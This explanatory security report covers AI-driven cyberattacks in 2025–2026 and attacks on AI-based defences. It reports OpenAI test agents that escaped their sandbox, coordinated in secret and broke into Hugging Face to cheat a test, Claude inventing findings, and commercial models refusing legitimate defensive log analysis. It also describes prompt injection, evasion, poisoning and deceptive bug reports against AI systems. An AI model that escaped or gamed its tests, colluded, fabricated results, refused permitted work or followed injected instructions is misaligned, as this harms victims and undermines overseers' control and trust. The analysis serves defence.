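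It is less clear what the percentage measures. In one example from Anthropic's account, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and use a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time spent at those stages, and the rest of their share presumably went into preparation. Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. That is a fair description of the labour, but it is misleading about who was in charge, because an operator who spends ten minutes approving an attack still decides whether it happens.

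Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could search for in their own logs, which some security researchers complained about at the time. It also gave no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells AI and its account ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

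But Anthropic also volunteered details that make its model look bad. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check every result. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors may also help explain why only a handful of break-ins succeeded, though Anthropic's bans and the targets' defences could have contributed. The account is credible on the general division of labour, but nobody outside the company can confirm the 80% to 90% figure.

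### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

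Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat after inferring that the site might hold solutions to the test. METR, a research organisation that later examined the agents' records, thinks they were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked.

Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a language model was sorting its alarms, and that several of them together exposed the break-in.

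According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's fuller report by the Italian technology firm noze, several layers of the defence raised alarms during the attack. But the system gave these alarms too low a priority, and nobody put them together in time. The agents were inside by Saturday 11 July and kept going until the security team cut off their network access on Monday. By noze's daily counts, more than 70% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, including the preparations, took place before the end of Saturday. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

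The language model helped Hugging Face find the intruder but did not give it much more time to respond. The company has since arranged for serious alarms to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

The damage was limited. According to Hugging Face's later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The company found no tampering with the public models or software packages that its users download. Its staff fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, and reported the attack to the police.

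### Reading 17,000 actions in a few hours

To replace every stolen key, Hugging Face's staff needed to know everything the attacking agents had touched. The log held more than 17,000 events, so they gave it to their own AI agents. Hugging Face reports that these agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from activity meant to distract. The work took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

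Much of the material was encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators found the rest after working out the attackers' key. A company that stopped at the simple search would have left many stolen credentials in use.

The comparison with days is the company's own estimate, and no team did the same job by hand. The speed of such an analysis is also easier to measure than its error rate. METR's investigators, who had even more records to read from the same incident, also relied on AI agents and called them "often-unreliable". Hugging Face published its full timeline on 27 July, eleven days after its first disclosure, so the fast reconstruction was a starting point for human work.

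### Why the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with frontier models from commercial providers. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that they treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords in the log from going to another company's servers. GLM-5.2 helped decrypt most of the attackers' commands. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

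The advice is sensible, but Hugging Face has an interest in giving it. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that the company is one of the largest distributors of open models and benefits if people think they need them. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. Its disclosure does not estimate how long the refusals delayed the work, and the company says it still finished the first analysis within hours. A smaller company without the hardware to run a large model, or staff who knew how, would have been worse off.

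The refusals were more than a simple malfunction, because the safeguards couldn't identify who was asking for help. The same problem had let the GTG-1002 operators use Claude for an attack ten months before, by claiming to be defenders. The models and filters had changed in between, so the two cases aren't a test of one system. A provider can do better if it has checked the customer's identity before an emergency. There is a larger dispute over how to decide who gets such access, and whether open-weight models are a safe alternative.

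### Why OpenAI took so long to stop its own agents

OpenAI owned the attacking agents and had logs of their work, but it did not learn of its part in the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the test, which they allow to continue | |
| 5 July | After another alarm, staff take a compromised internal service offline | |
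| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | | The agents are inside until staff cut their access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A further alarm prompts a new investigation | |
| 20 July | Staff connect the agents with the intrusion and begin shutting down the test | Staff confirm that stolen credentials match |
| 21 July | The company discloses its part | |

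The detectors raised a true alarm on 27 June, and responders correctly traced it to the test. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. An alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a test of hacking, because everyone expects suspicious activity there. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the importance of those messages, and that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

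On 20 July OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had left behind, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, so the two investigations evidently concerned the same incident. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked the test from running again and cut the research machines' access to the internet. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the experimental model mainly responsible.

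OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but OpenAI did not use this monitoring in the test, where the models needed more watching because they were running with fewer safeguards than usual.

### How many agents took part

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents involved. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most took no part in the attack.

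Blocking one of the 700 agents achieved little because they cooperated. An agent that found a password could post it for the rest, and an agent whose run ended could leave its work to others.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They studied the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The figures are approximate because the records lacked a small part of the agents' communication and some counts depend on AI classification. However, the investigators saw the raw records and were free to contradict OpenAI.

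### ARTEX

The GTG-1002 operators built their own system for directing Claude, but a year later anyone could download such a system. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing (breaking into a network with the owner's permission, to find its weak points). The user describes a goal in everyday language, and a group of AI agents pursues it with little further direction. According to the alert, most of which appears in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals and others have used ARTEX without permission since at least August, against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and many other targets.

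In some ARTEX intrusions, according to the FBI, the attackers went from choosing a target to administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI gives no average time. ARTEX sends so many requests that it may well set off a victim's detectors, but the attack can be over before people have agreed on a response. Hugging Face needed a weekend to respond, which would have been too slow against an attack at that speed.

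ARTEX relies on an outside AI model. It can use Claude or OpenAI's GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose the Flash models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. These models are capable and cheap, and they showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. The defence that worked against GTG-1002 depended on the whole campaign passing through Anthropic's model, where Anthropic could see it. That defence doesn't work against ARTEX, because a user banned by one provider can connect the program to another.

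The tool itself is no easier to withdraw. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, Greig (2026) reports that its developer, identified as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and took it off GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. The FBI dates its release to about three months earlier. By the time it was removed, other people had copied and altered it, and a commercial edition is also circulating. In early November the security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The number of criminal users could be lower, because some panels may belong to legitimate testers, or higher, because the count misses panels on private networks.

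### Attempts and confirmed breaches

The figure most often repeated from the FBI's alert is 2,250. ConnectWise sells software that other firms use to manage and back up their computers, and intruders who had compromised its cloud backup service used it to try to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customer organisations. Several news reports wrongly said these attempts succeeded. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, wrote that the attack enabled access to the 2,250, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) made the same mistake. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) correctly states that the number refers to attempted access.

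iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gathers figures from security companies and the police that help separate the two.

| Campaign | Organisations attacked | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise | Sign-ins attempted at more than 2,250 | At least 162 compromised |
| Espionage by a Chinese group, Vapor Panda | More than 200, in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
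| South Korean banks | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | Data on about 67,000 people taken |
| A criminal gang in South Korea | More than 90 | About 8.2 million records taken, seven suspects arrested |

In the ConnectWise case, about 7% of the attempts are known to have led to a breach. For Vapor Panda the share is under 5%, but the sources conflict. The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breaches in 11 days, citing CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated the group. The lower count, "at least nine", is a minimum, so both could in principle be right. But The Vanguard USA also mistook ConnectWise's attempted sign-ins for successful ones, so the lower count is safer to use until both can be checked against CrowdStrike's own.

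Attackers can breach many organisations despite a low success rate when attempts cost almost nothing. The intruders in the ConnectWise campaign didn't need to choose their targets carefully, and their 162 breaches far exceed the handful that Anthropic confirmed for GTG-1002. But the figures don't show how much ARTEX added, because a person with a simple script could also have tried the same stolen access on 2,250 organisations. The gang in South Korea used ARTEX for most but not all of its thefts, and the bank attacker combined it with Claude Code.

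Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November and revealed a campaign to steal access keys for commercial AI models. The thieves used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. Amazon had only moderate confidence in part of its analysis and could not confirm the successes that the agents reported on other people's systems. This caution is reasonable, since Claude invented passwords in 2025, and even the attackers may not know which of the reported successes were real.

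### The outages of November 2026

The FBI's alert appeared during a run of computer failures in the United States. Microsoft's office software had gone down the day before. On the day of the alert, the aviation authority halted flights nationwide for hours, and large banks had trouble the following Monday. A post about the alert from the FBI's Dallas office drew more than five million views, and many people connected the alert with the failures.

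No evidence supports the connection. Stanton reported that, as of 17 November, officials had not attributed any of the outages to ARTEX, to AI or to a cyberattack. Faulty network equipment caused the halt to flights, and Microsoft blamed a technical fault. The causes of some other failures were still unclear. Hackers did use a flaw in a service called Optimizely to insert malicious code into the websites of at least 178 organisations that Monday, but nobody has tied that attack to ARTEX either.

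### Human direction and what stopped the attacks

| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people told the agents to do | Break into chosen targets | Solve a test | Reach a goal the user set |
| What people approved along the way | The main steps of each attack | Nothing | Usually little |
| Who raised the alarm | The AI provider | The victim | Security companies and police, in the reported cases |
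| What ended it | Anthropic banned the accounts | The victim cut off access, then OpenAI ended the test | Arrests ended one gang's attacks, but the tool is still available |

The available defences depend on how much a person directs the attack. GTG-1002's attack had to wait for a person at each important step, which gave defenders a little time, and its operators had accounts that could be banned. An ARTEX user hands over most of those decisions, which helps explain the three-hour break-ins, but he still has a motive and can go to prison. In the Hugging Face attack, the threat of punishment could have deterred only the agents' developers, who had not intended it to happen. Schneier on Security asked why the US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under computer-crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped and led to its author's conviction.

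AI contributed most to the defence at Hugging Face, where it sorted the alarms and then read the log. At Anthropic it helped with the investigation. The defensive work reported in the ARTEX cases mostly used older methods, such as decoys, rules for recognising the tool's traffic, and arrests. Greig also links to a report that ConnectWise suspended its backup service, a crude measure that requires no AI. In every case people made the decisions that ended the attack or reduced its reach, and the longest delays came before those decisions.

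### Which ordinary precautions would have helped

None of these attackers needed a technique that was new to defenders. GTG-1002 used mostly standard, freely available hacking tools. Without details of the individual break-ins, nobody can say which precaution would have prevented them, but defences that detect those tools when a human runs them should also detect them when Claude does.

noze argues that three common configuration mistakes caused the worst of the damage at Hugging Face. A shared account had administrator rights over several groups of machines because of an old error, and two important keys were stored where a compromised machine could read them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) recommends measures that predate language models, namely isolating any machine that runs other people's code, giving each account only the rights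 it needs, and issuing credentials that soon expire. These measures would probably not have kept the agents out, since the agents entered through flaws in Hugging Face's own software that the company didn't know about, but they would have confined the agents to a much smaller part of the network. noze quotes the company's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

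At OpenAI, patching could not have been enough, because the agents found flaws that the software's maker did not know about. But the company could have cut off the test's route to the internet after the alarm of 27 June, rather than on 20 July. This would have interrupted some research, because many of the experiments needed to download software, but that harm is small compared with the harm from the intrusion.

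The FBI's recommendations for defending against ARTEX are almost entirely routine. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that the FBI advises organisations to inventory everything they expose to the internet, let only trusted networks reach the controls of their cloud systems, limit each program's permissions and the rate of requests it will accept, and search for passwords left in public places. The inventory matters most because ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems that a human attacker with thirty targets might never have got round to, such as a supplier portal or an old service that somebody forgot to switch off.

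A company can follow all of this advice and still be breached through a supplier. ConnectWise's customers had given its backup service access to their systems because the service couldn't work without it. They could have restricted that access and watched for odd sign-ins, but they couldn't secure ConnectWise's own systems. If an attack takes three hours, a company whose staff answer alarms only on weekdays has to choose between paying people to be on call outside working hours and letting software disconnect machines automatically.

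## How attackers mislead or take over the defending system

A defending program has to read what attackers write, including their files, web requests, attempted usernames and bug reports. It may have permission to open every log, lock accounts and disconnect machines. Attackers can therefore gain by making the program overlook them or use its permissions on their behalf. The National Academies warn that deploying AI tools quickly may create new vulnerabilities in security systems.

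### Making a malicious file look harmless

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a file until the detector's score drops below the alarm threshold. Call the file *x*, its score *s(x)*, the threshold *t* and the change *δ*. The attacker wants the smallest change that works:

**minimise ‖δ‖ subject to s(x + δ) < t**

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and the altered file must still do its job. An attacker who has a copy of the detector's model can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. An attacker who sees only the verdict has to submit one version after another. Changes to a program file needn't be small. Extra text in the file can alter the features a detector measures without altering what the program does, according to CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack*.

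In 2019 two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber fooled an antivirus product from Cylance, whose neural network scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000. They bought a copy and found that Cylance had favoured certain legitimate programs to avoid false alarms on them, as Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reported. When they added text from one of these programs, an online game, to malicious files, the score of the WannaCry ransomware rose from −1,000 to 545, and about 84% of 384 malicious files got past the detector. Cylance found a success rate of 50% in its own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). At either rate, an attacker would have needed little effort to get malware past the product.

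Cylance sent its customers a fix within three days of learning about the problem. The fix added checks for tampering and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected attackers to still have many ways to exploit the remaining features, and advised makers of such products to keep using signatures and rules as well. Cylance already had both, but its neural network took precedence over them.

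Other detectors vary widely in how well they resist altered files. The winner of a 2019 contest evaded detection every time by adding text to files. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, added random or harmless data to files and fooled MalConv, a research detector that reads a file's raw bytes, with at most 1% of them. Even an attack that used full knowledge of the model worked on only 16.8%. A company can't tell from these results how robust its own detector is, so it has to test that detector with altered files.

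### Corrupting what the detector learns

In data poisoning, the attacker interferes with what the detector learns. Suppose a program measures how much data an employee sends out each day. It raises an alarm when the amount *x* exceeds 1.5 times the normal level *m*, and each day it updates the normal level to 0.9*m* + 0.1*x*. An intruder who always sends 1.4*m* never sets off the alarm, but he raises the normal level by 4% a day. After 60 days, the normal level has risen about tenfold. A second, fixed limit at three times the original level would catch him on about the twentieth day, but it would also raise a false alarm if the employee's legitimate work changed that much.

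An attacker can poison a classifier by corrupting its training examples, for instance by getting malicious files into the collection of harmless ones. Developers can make this harder by recording where each example came from, limiting how many come from one contributor, and testing each new version of the classifier on files that outsiders can't change.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts list data poisoning as a threat in their guidance on AI agents. Documented poisoning attacks on working security products are hard to find, but accidental flaws show how one might work. Cylance's bias towards a game was one such accident. Canale found another in MalConv, which wrongly flagged only 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools missing from its training data. It had partly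 learned to recognise the tools instead of the malware. An attacker who supplied some of the training files could create such a shortcut on purpose. A second model, which examined the structure of the files, largely avoided the mistake.

### Hiding messages in logs and files

Detectors based on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the model reads. The model may follow them as if they came from its owner, because it receives its owner's instructions and the data as one stream of text. Web servers log the addresses visitors request and the usernames they try, so an attacker can get text to a model that reads those logs just by sending a request.

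Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted such text in artificial records of attacks and had GPT-4o mini, an older model, analyse them. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did so 68% of the time. That fell to 15% when the model's instructions described the records as untrusted data. Summaries were easier to manipulate, and text that imitated the records' formatting made the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. The model seldom called the attack harmless outright, so a check for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. The best defence they tried cut the planted text's average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

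Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an attacker could put a phishing link in a log, and how Google's assistant could then show that link to someone who asked it to analyse the log. Google has since fixed the problem, according to SecurityWeek.

Some malware now contains text written for AI tools, a practice that Fetterman (2026) calls "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. In June 2026 researchers found a malicious program, which they linked to North Korea, with 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis (Infosecurity Magazine, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*). In August the security company ESET found that a script from a Russia-aligned group contained a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that an AI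 model's safeguards would make it refuse to read on (Help Net Security, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, 2026). Neither report shows that the trick worked. Defenders can benefit from it if they treat a refusal or an unfinished analysis as a reason to quarantine the file.

Believable false claims are harder to defend against than instructions planted by an attacker. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious file is disguised as security software and includes innocent explanations for its suspicious functions. The model analysing the file follows its owner's instructions and still reaches the wrong conclusion. Telling it to treat everything in the file as data doesn't help, because it can still be misled by false claims in the data.

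Canale tested lies of this kind in a simulated company network. An AI attacker wrote a cover story into the fields it controlled, saw the defender's verdict and tried again. The weaker of two defending models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without trickery. The attacker got six more past it at the first attempt and 15 within eight. Gemini 4 was harder to fool. It dismissed four of 28 attacks without trickery and four more after one attempt, and further attempts added none. With both models, ordinary mistakes let through at least as many attacks as the lies did.

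Attackers can also hide malicious code in a large file. Cloudflare found real attempts to mislead its AI detection in March 2026 and tested seven models on 100 malicious scripts. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), misleading comments worked best when they made up a tiny part of the file, cutting detection to 53%. In the largest files, detection was only 12% to 18% with or without such comments, because the malicious lines were lost among harmless code. Removing comments and known harmless code before the model reads a file should reduce both problems.

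### Turning the defender's tools against it

A misled program with wide permissions can do damage directly, while one that only writes reports gives a bad answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs patches on all of a company's devices. An employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Because the agent is a trusted user, its actions look legitimate in any remaining records.

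The agencies recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible and using them only for low-risk tasks. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of automated defence, since a program that expels intruders needs the power to disconnect machines. A company can instead give the model that reads attackers' text no permission to act, and have a simple program accept only a short list of requests from it.

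Programs that write patches can also be misled, because anyone can send them a bug report. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, produced 51 deceptive reports about five popular Python projects and gave them to an AI repair agent working on copies of the code. Some reports said that a security fix had broken something and asked the agent to undo it. The agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

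| Aim of the report | Reports | Succeeded | Flagged by at least one filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a flaw in the code | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Make the project's tests leak secrets or run hostile code | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Waste time and computing power | 13 | 13 | 3 |

Together, the filters flagged 32 reports, or 62%, before the repair agent saw them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites this as the detection rate of automated defences, and adds that attacking costs about a thousandth as much as defending. In the original results, the best single filter caught 47%. GitHub's review tool Copilot raised a security concern about 58% of the finished patches, though often in comments it marked as low-confidence, and a person still had to judge them. All the filters and Copilot together caught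 72%.

A deceptive report cost about $0.0003 to write, and checking it with the best filter cost about nine times as much. Running the repair agent on it cost far more, at $0.87, so even a filter that misses half of the deceptive reports can save money. But the best filter also flagged three of 100 genuine reports. If one report in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one in 65 of its alarms will be true, and these costs leave out the time people spend checking the alarms.

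The filters used models from 2025, but newer models also approve bad patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Nobody had designed these patches to deceive, so the result doesn't show how well the model resists attackers.

### Overwhelming the reviewers

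The filters missed most of the reports that only wasted time, and an attacker can send these in large numbers. Suppose a team can check 100 alarms a day and normally gets 100. If an attacker adds 900 false ones that look just like the rest, each real alarm has a 10% chance of being checked that day.

The maintainers of curl faced a flood of this kind in 2025, with no sign of a coordinated attack. They received a record number of security reports, but the valid share fell from its usual 15% to 5%, according to Happe and colleagues. Many senders probably wanted the reward curl paid for genuine flaws, and the project stopped paying it in early 2026. The quality of reports later improved so much that the maintainers spent hours a day on good ones. Removing the reward may discourage people who want money, but it won't stop someone who wants to waste the maintainers' time.

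Floods of harmless events can also mislead software. One detector that Canale tested gave less weight to an event the more often it occurred, which normally reduces false alarms. When the simulated staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the detector found only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. An attacker who could cause enough harmless events of the right kind might get the same result. A separate detector that examined the contents of each program found 95% of these attacks, because its score didn't depend on how many other programs people had installed.

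### How each side learns from the other

Publishing a detector helps attackers work out what to avoid, and each new attack gives defenders an example to train on. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research that predicted blunt orders would work on an AI model 92% of the time. They never succeeded against the real model, probably because its developers had trained it to resist them. This resistance gives attackers a reason to switch to false authority and cover stories.

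Retraining works well when attacks change gradually. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of data and tested it on the next eleven. It detected 97% to 99% of malware from families in its training data, but 70% to 96% from new families. The new families' share of each month's malware grew to 18%. With monthly retraining, the classifier detected at least 96% of malware overall. Unfamiliar kinds of attack were much harder to detect in the simulated network, where a complete defence detected 88% of attacks of the types its designer had used to tune the rules, and only 17% of other types.

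Attackers can also do much of their learning in private by buying a security product and testing their files on it, as Skylight Cyber did. Defenders usually see a new attack only after somebody has used it, though decoys can shorten that delay.

### One blind spot in many organisations

If 100 companies use the same model with the same settings, a file that fools one of them will fool them all. Suppose each company's detector misses one attack in ten. On average, ten companies will miss an attack, whether or not they share a detector. If their detectors err independently, at least one company will almost certainly notice the attack and can warn the rest, but if the detectors are identical, there is a 10% chance that nobody notices. An attacker who can test files beforehand will choose one that they all miss. Cylance's customers were exposed in this way, although sharing a product also meant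 the company could send them all the same fix within days.

Using a variety of detectors helps only if they fail on different inputs. Products from different companies may rely on the same language model, and Cloudflare's results with large files suggest that different models may have the same weakness. Each extra detector also adds false alarms.

Keeping a detector's workings secret slows attackers down, but they can still learn from its verdicts, much as terrorists can probe an airport's secret profile. Limiting attempts or hiding the verdicts would have protected Flash-Lite somewhat, because Canale's attacker fooled it more than twice as often with eight attempts as with one. Neither measure would have helped Gemini 4, because every lie that fooled it worked the first time.

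Fixed rules outside the model can limit what an attacker gains by deceiving it. In Canale's recommended design, a rule sends the most serious alarms straight to analysts, and the model may dismiss other alarms only if it reports at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, but it dismissed four attacks in three further simulations.

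Such rules can't catch an attack that no detector has flagged. The confidence rule also depends on the model's own report of its confidence. A smaller model reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the rule never restrained it, and it missed 15 of the 25 attacks.

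## Letting the defending system act without human approval

An intruder can keep working while a company's analysts decide how to respond to a serious alarm, but if software responds at once, a false alarm can cause the kind of outage the company wanted to prevent. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, who says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. The article adds that people alone can't respond in time to an intrusion that goes from first foothold to stolen data in minutes.

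### A rule for when to act at once

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *L* the loss the defender avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of acting on a harmless case. Acting at once saves *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile if

**p·L > (1 − p)·C**

Solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

**p = C / (L + C)**

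The rule leaves out the harm done by the action when the alarm is true, because a person would have taken the same step a little later anyway.

Here are two invented cases. The last row assumes that 9% of alarms are true, which is the rate for the detector in the first section (99% detection, 0.1% false alarms) when one case in 10,000 is a threat.

| | Isolating one laptop | Cutting off a hospital's network |
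|---|---|---|
| Cost if the alarm is false (*C*) | £200 | £2 million |
| Loss avoided if it is true (*L*) | £50,000 | £5 million |
| Break-even point | 0.4% | 29% |
| Average result of acting at once when *p* = 9% | Gain of about £4,300 | Loss of about £1.4 million |

Software should isolate a laptop without human approval even if about 249 of every 250 alarms are false, but the same detector shouldn't be able to shut down a hospital.

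*L* depends on how long the defender would otherwise wait. If the hospital pays someone on call to decide within five minutes, and this cuts *L* to £500,000, the break-even point rises to 80%. Employing people at night is therefore an alternative to letting software act. The hospital can also look for a smaller action, such as disconnecting only the affected servers. If that costs £100,000 and avoids £3 million of the loss, the break-even point is about 3%. At *p* = 9%, the software should disconnect those servers at once and leave the rest of the network to a person.

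These figures are hard to estimate. The hospital's *C* includes harm to patients whose treatment is delayed, and if it could be between £1 million and £4 million, the break-even point could be between 17% and 44%. A defender can estimate *p* from the share of similar past alarms that proved true. It shouldn't use the confidence that a language model reports, since one of the models Canale tested reported 90% for everything.

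The rule also treats each alarm separately. Isolating one laptop costs £200, but isolating 5,000 at once stops the whole company, which costs far more than 5,000 times £200. An attacker who learns what triggers the response may set it off on purpose so that the defender causes the outage. The rule covers only actions on the defender's own machines, not automatic retaliation against another state, where a false alarm could start a conflict.

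### Chismon's argument about delegation

In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically* by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. Chismon builds on the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin (2026) reports Chismon's argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

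An attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has succeeded, because the exploit works or the planted malware contacts its owner. An attacking AI agent can therefore try something, see the result and try again. Defenders often have no such signal. If a quiet week follows a change to the firewall, the change may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have attacked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender makes changes to systems that people are using. A patch can take down a company's remote access, and a new firewall rule can block part of its business.

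Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, so defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. He writes that some board members would see a botched defence that shuts down the company's computers as much like a successful attack, except that they would have someone to blame.

If he is right about boards, managers will also misapply the decision rule. A manager who expects more blame for an automatic outage than for a slow approval will treat *C* as larger than it is for the company, and will wait for approval too often.

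Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that attackers can't leave an agent unsupervised either. In Global Security Mag's *“AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders”, UK official warns*, he points out that an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can get its operator arrested. An engineer whose agent breaks remote access may face discipline or a lawsuit, but usually not arrest. Krell therefore sees the defender's problem as internal procedure, which a company can change. The risk of arrest does little to deter state groups that their own government protects. Many criminals also seem willing to take the risk, since tools like ARTEX trade stealth for speed.

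Chismon's claim about missing signals doesn't apply to all defensive work. A cyber reasoning system gets a clear signal when a program crashes, and a decoy gives one when somebody touches it. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC notes that defenders can automate penetration tests and vulnerability searches with little risk to the business, because this work tests software before it goes live and leaves repairs to the developers. Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to live systems, which are the changes that expel an intruder.

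### The five tests

The NCSC's framework for judging how risky it is to automate a defensive action has five tests: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these words, in their everyday sense, to the two invented cases.

| Test | Isolating one laptop | Cutting off a hospital's network |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine | Every ward, and any clinic that shares the network |
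| Impact | One person can't work | Staff lose access to records and test results |
| Criticality | Usually low | Very high, because patients' safety depends on it |
| Predictability | High | Low, because old equipment may fail in unexpected ways |
| Reversibility | Staff can reconnect it in minutes | Restarting may take days, and nobody can undo a missed treatment |

In the decision rule, reach, impact and criticality determine how large *C* is, and reversibility determines how long the harm lasts. Predictability affects how far the defender can trust its estimate. None of the five tests covers the harm caused by waiting, so an organisation also needs to estimate *p* and *L*. Otherwise it might keep asking for approval even where delay does more harm than an occasional mistake.

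The lowest-risk actions are often those where AI only advises a person, for example by summarising reports about new threats. Chismon wants researchers to find ways to prove that other actions are safe too. An AI system might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, so that the organisation could close all the others. Or it might examine a program's code to find every network connection the program could make, so that a firewall could block everything else without breaking the program.

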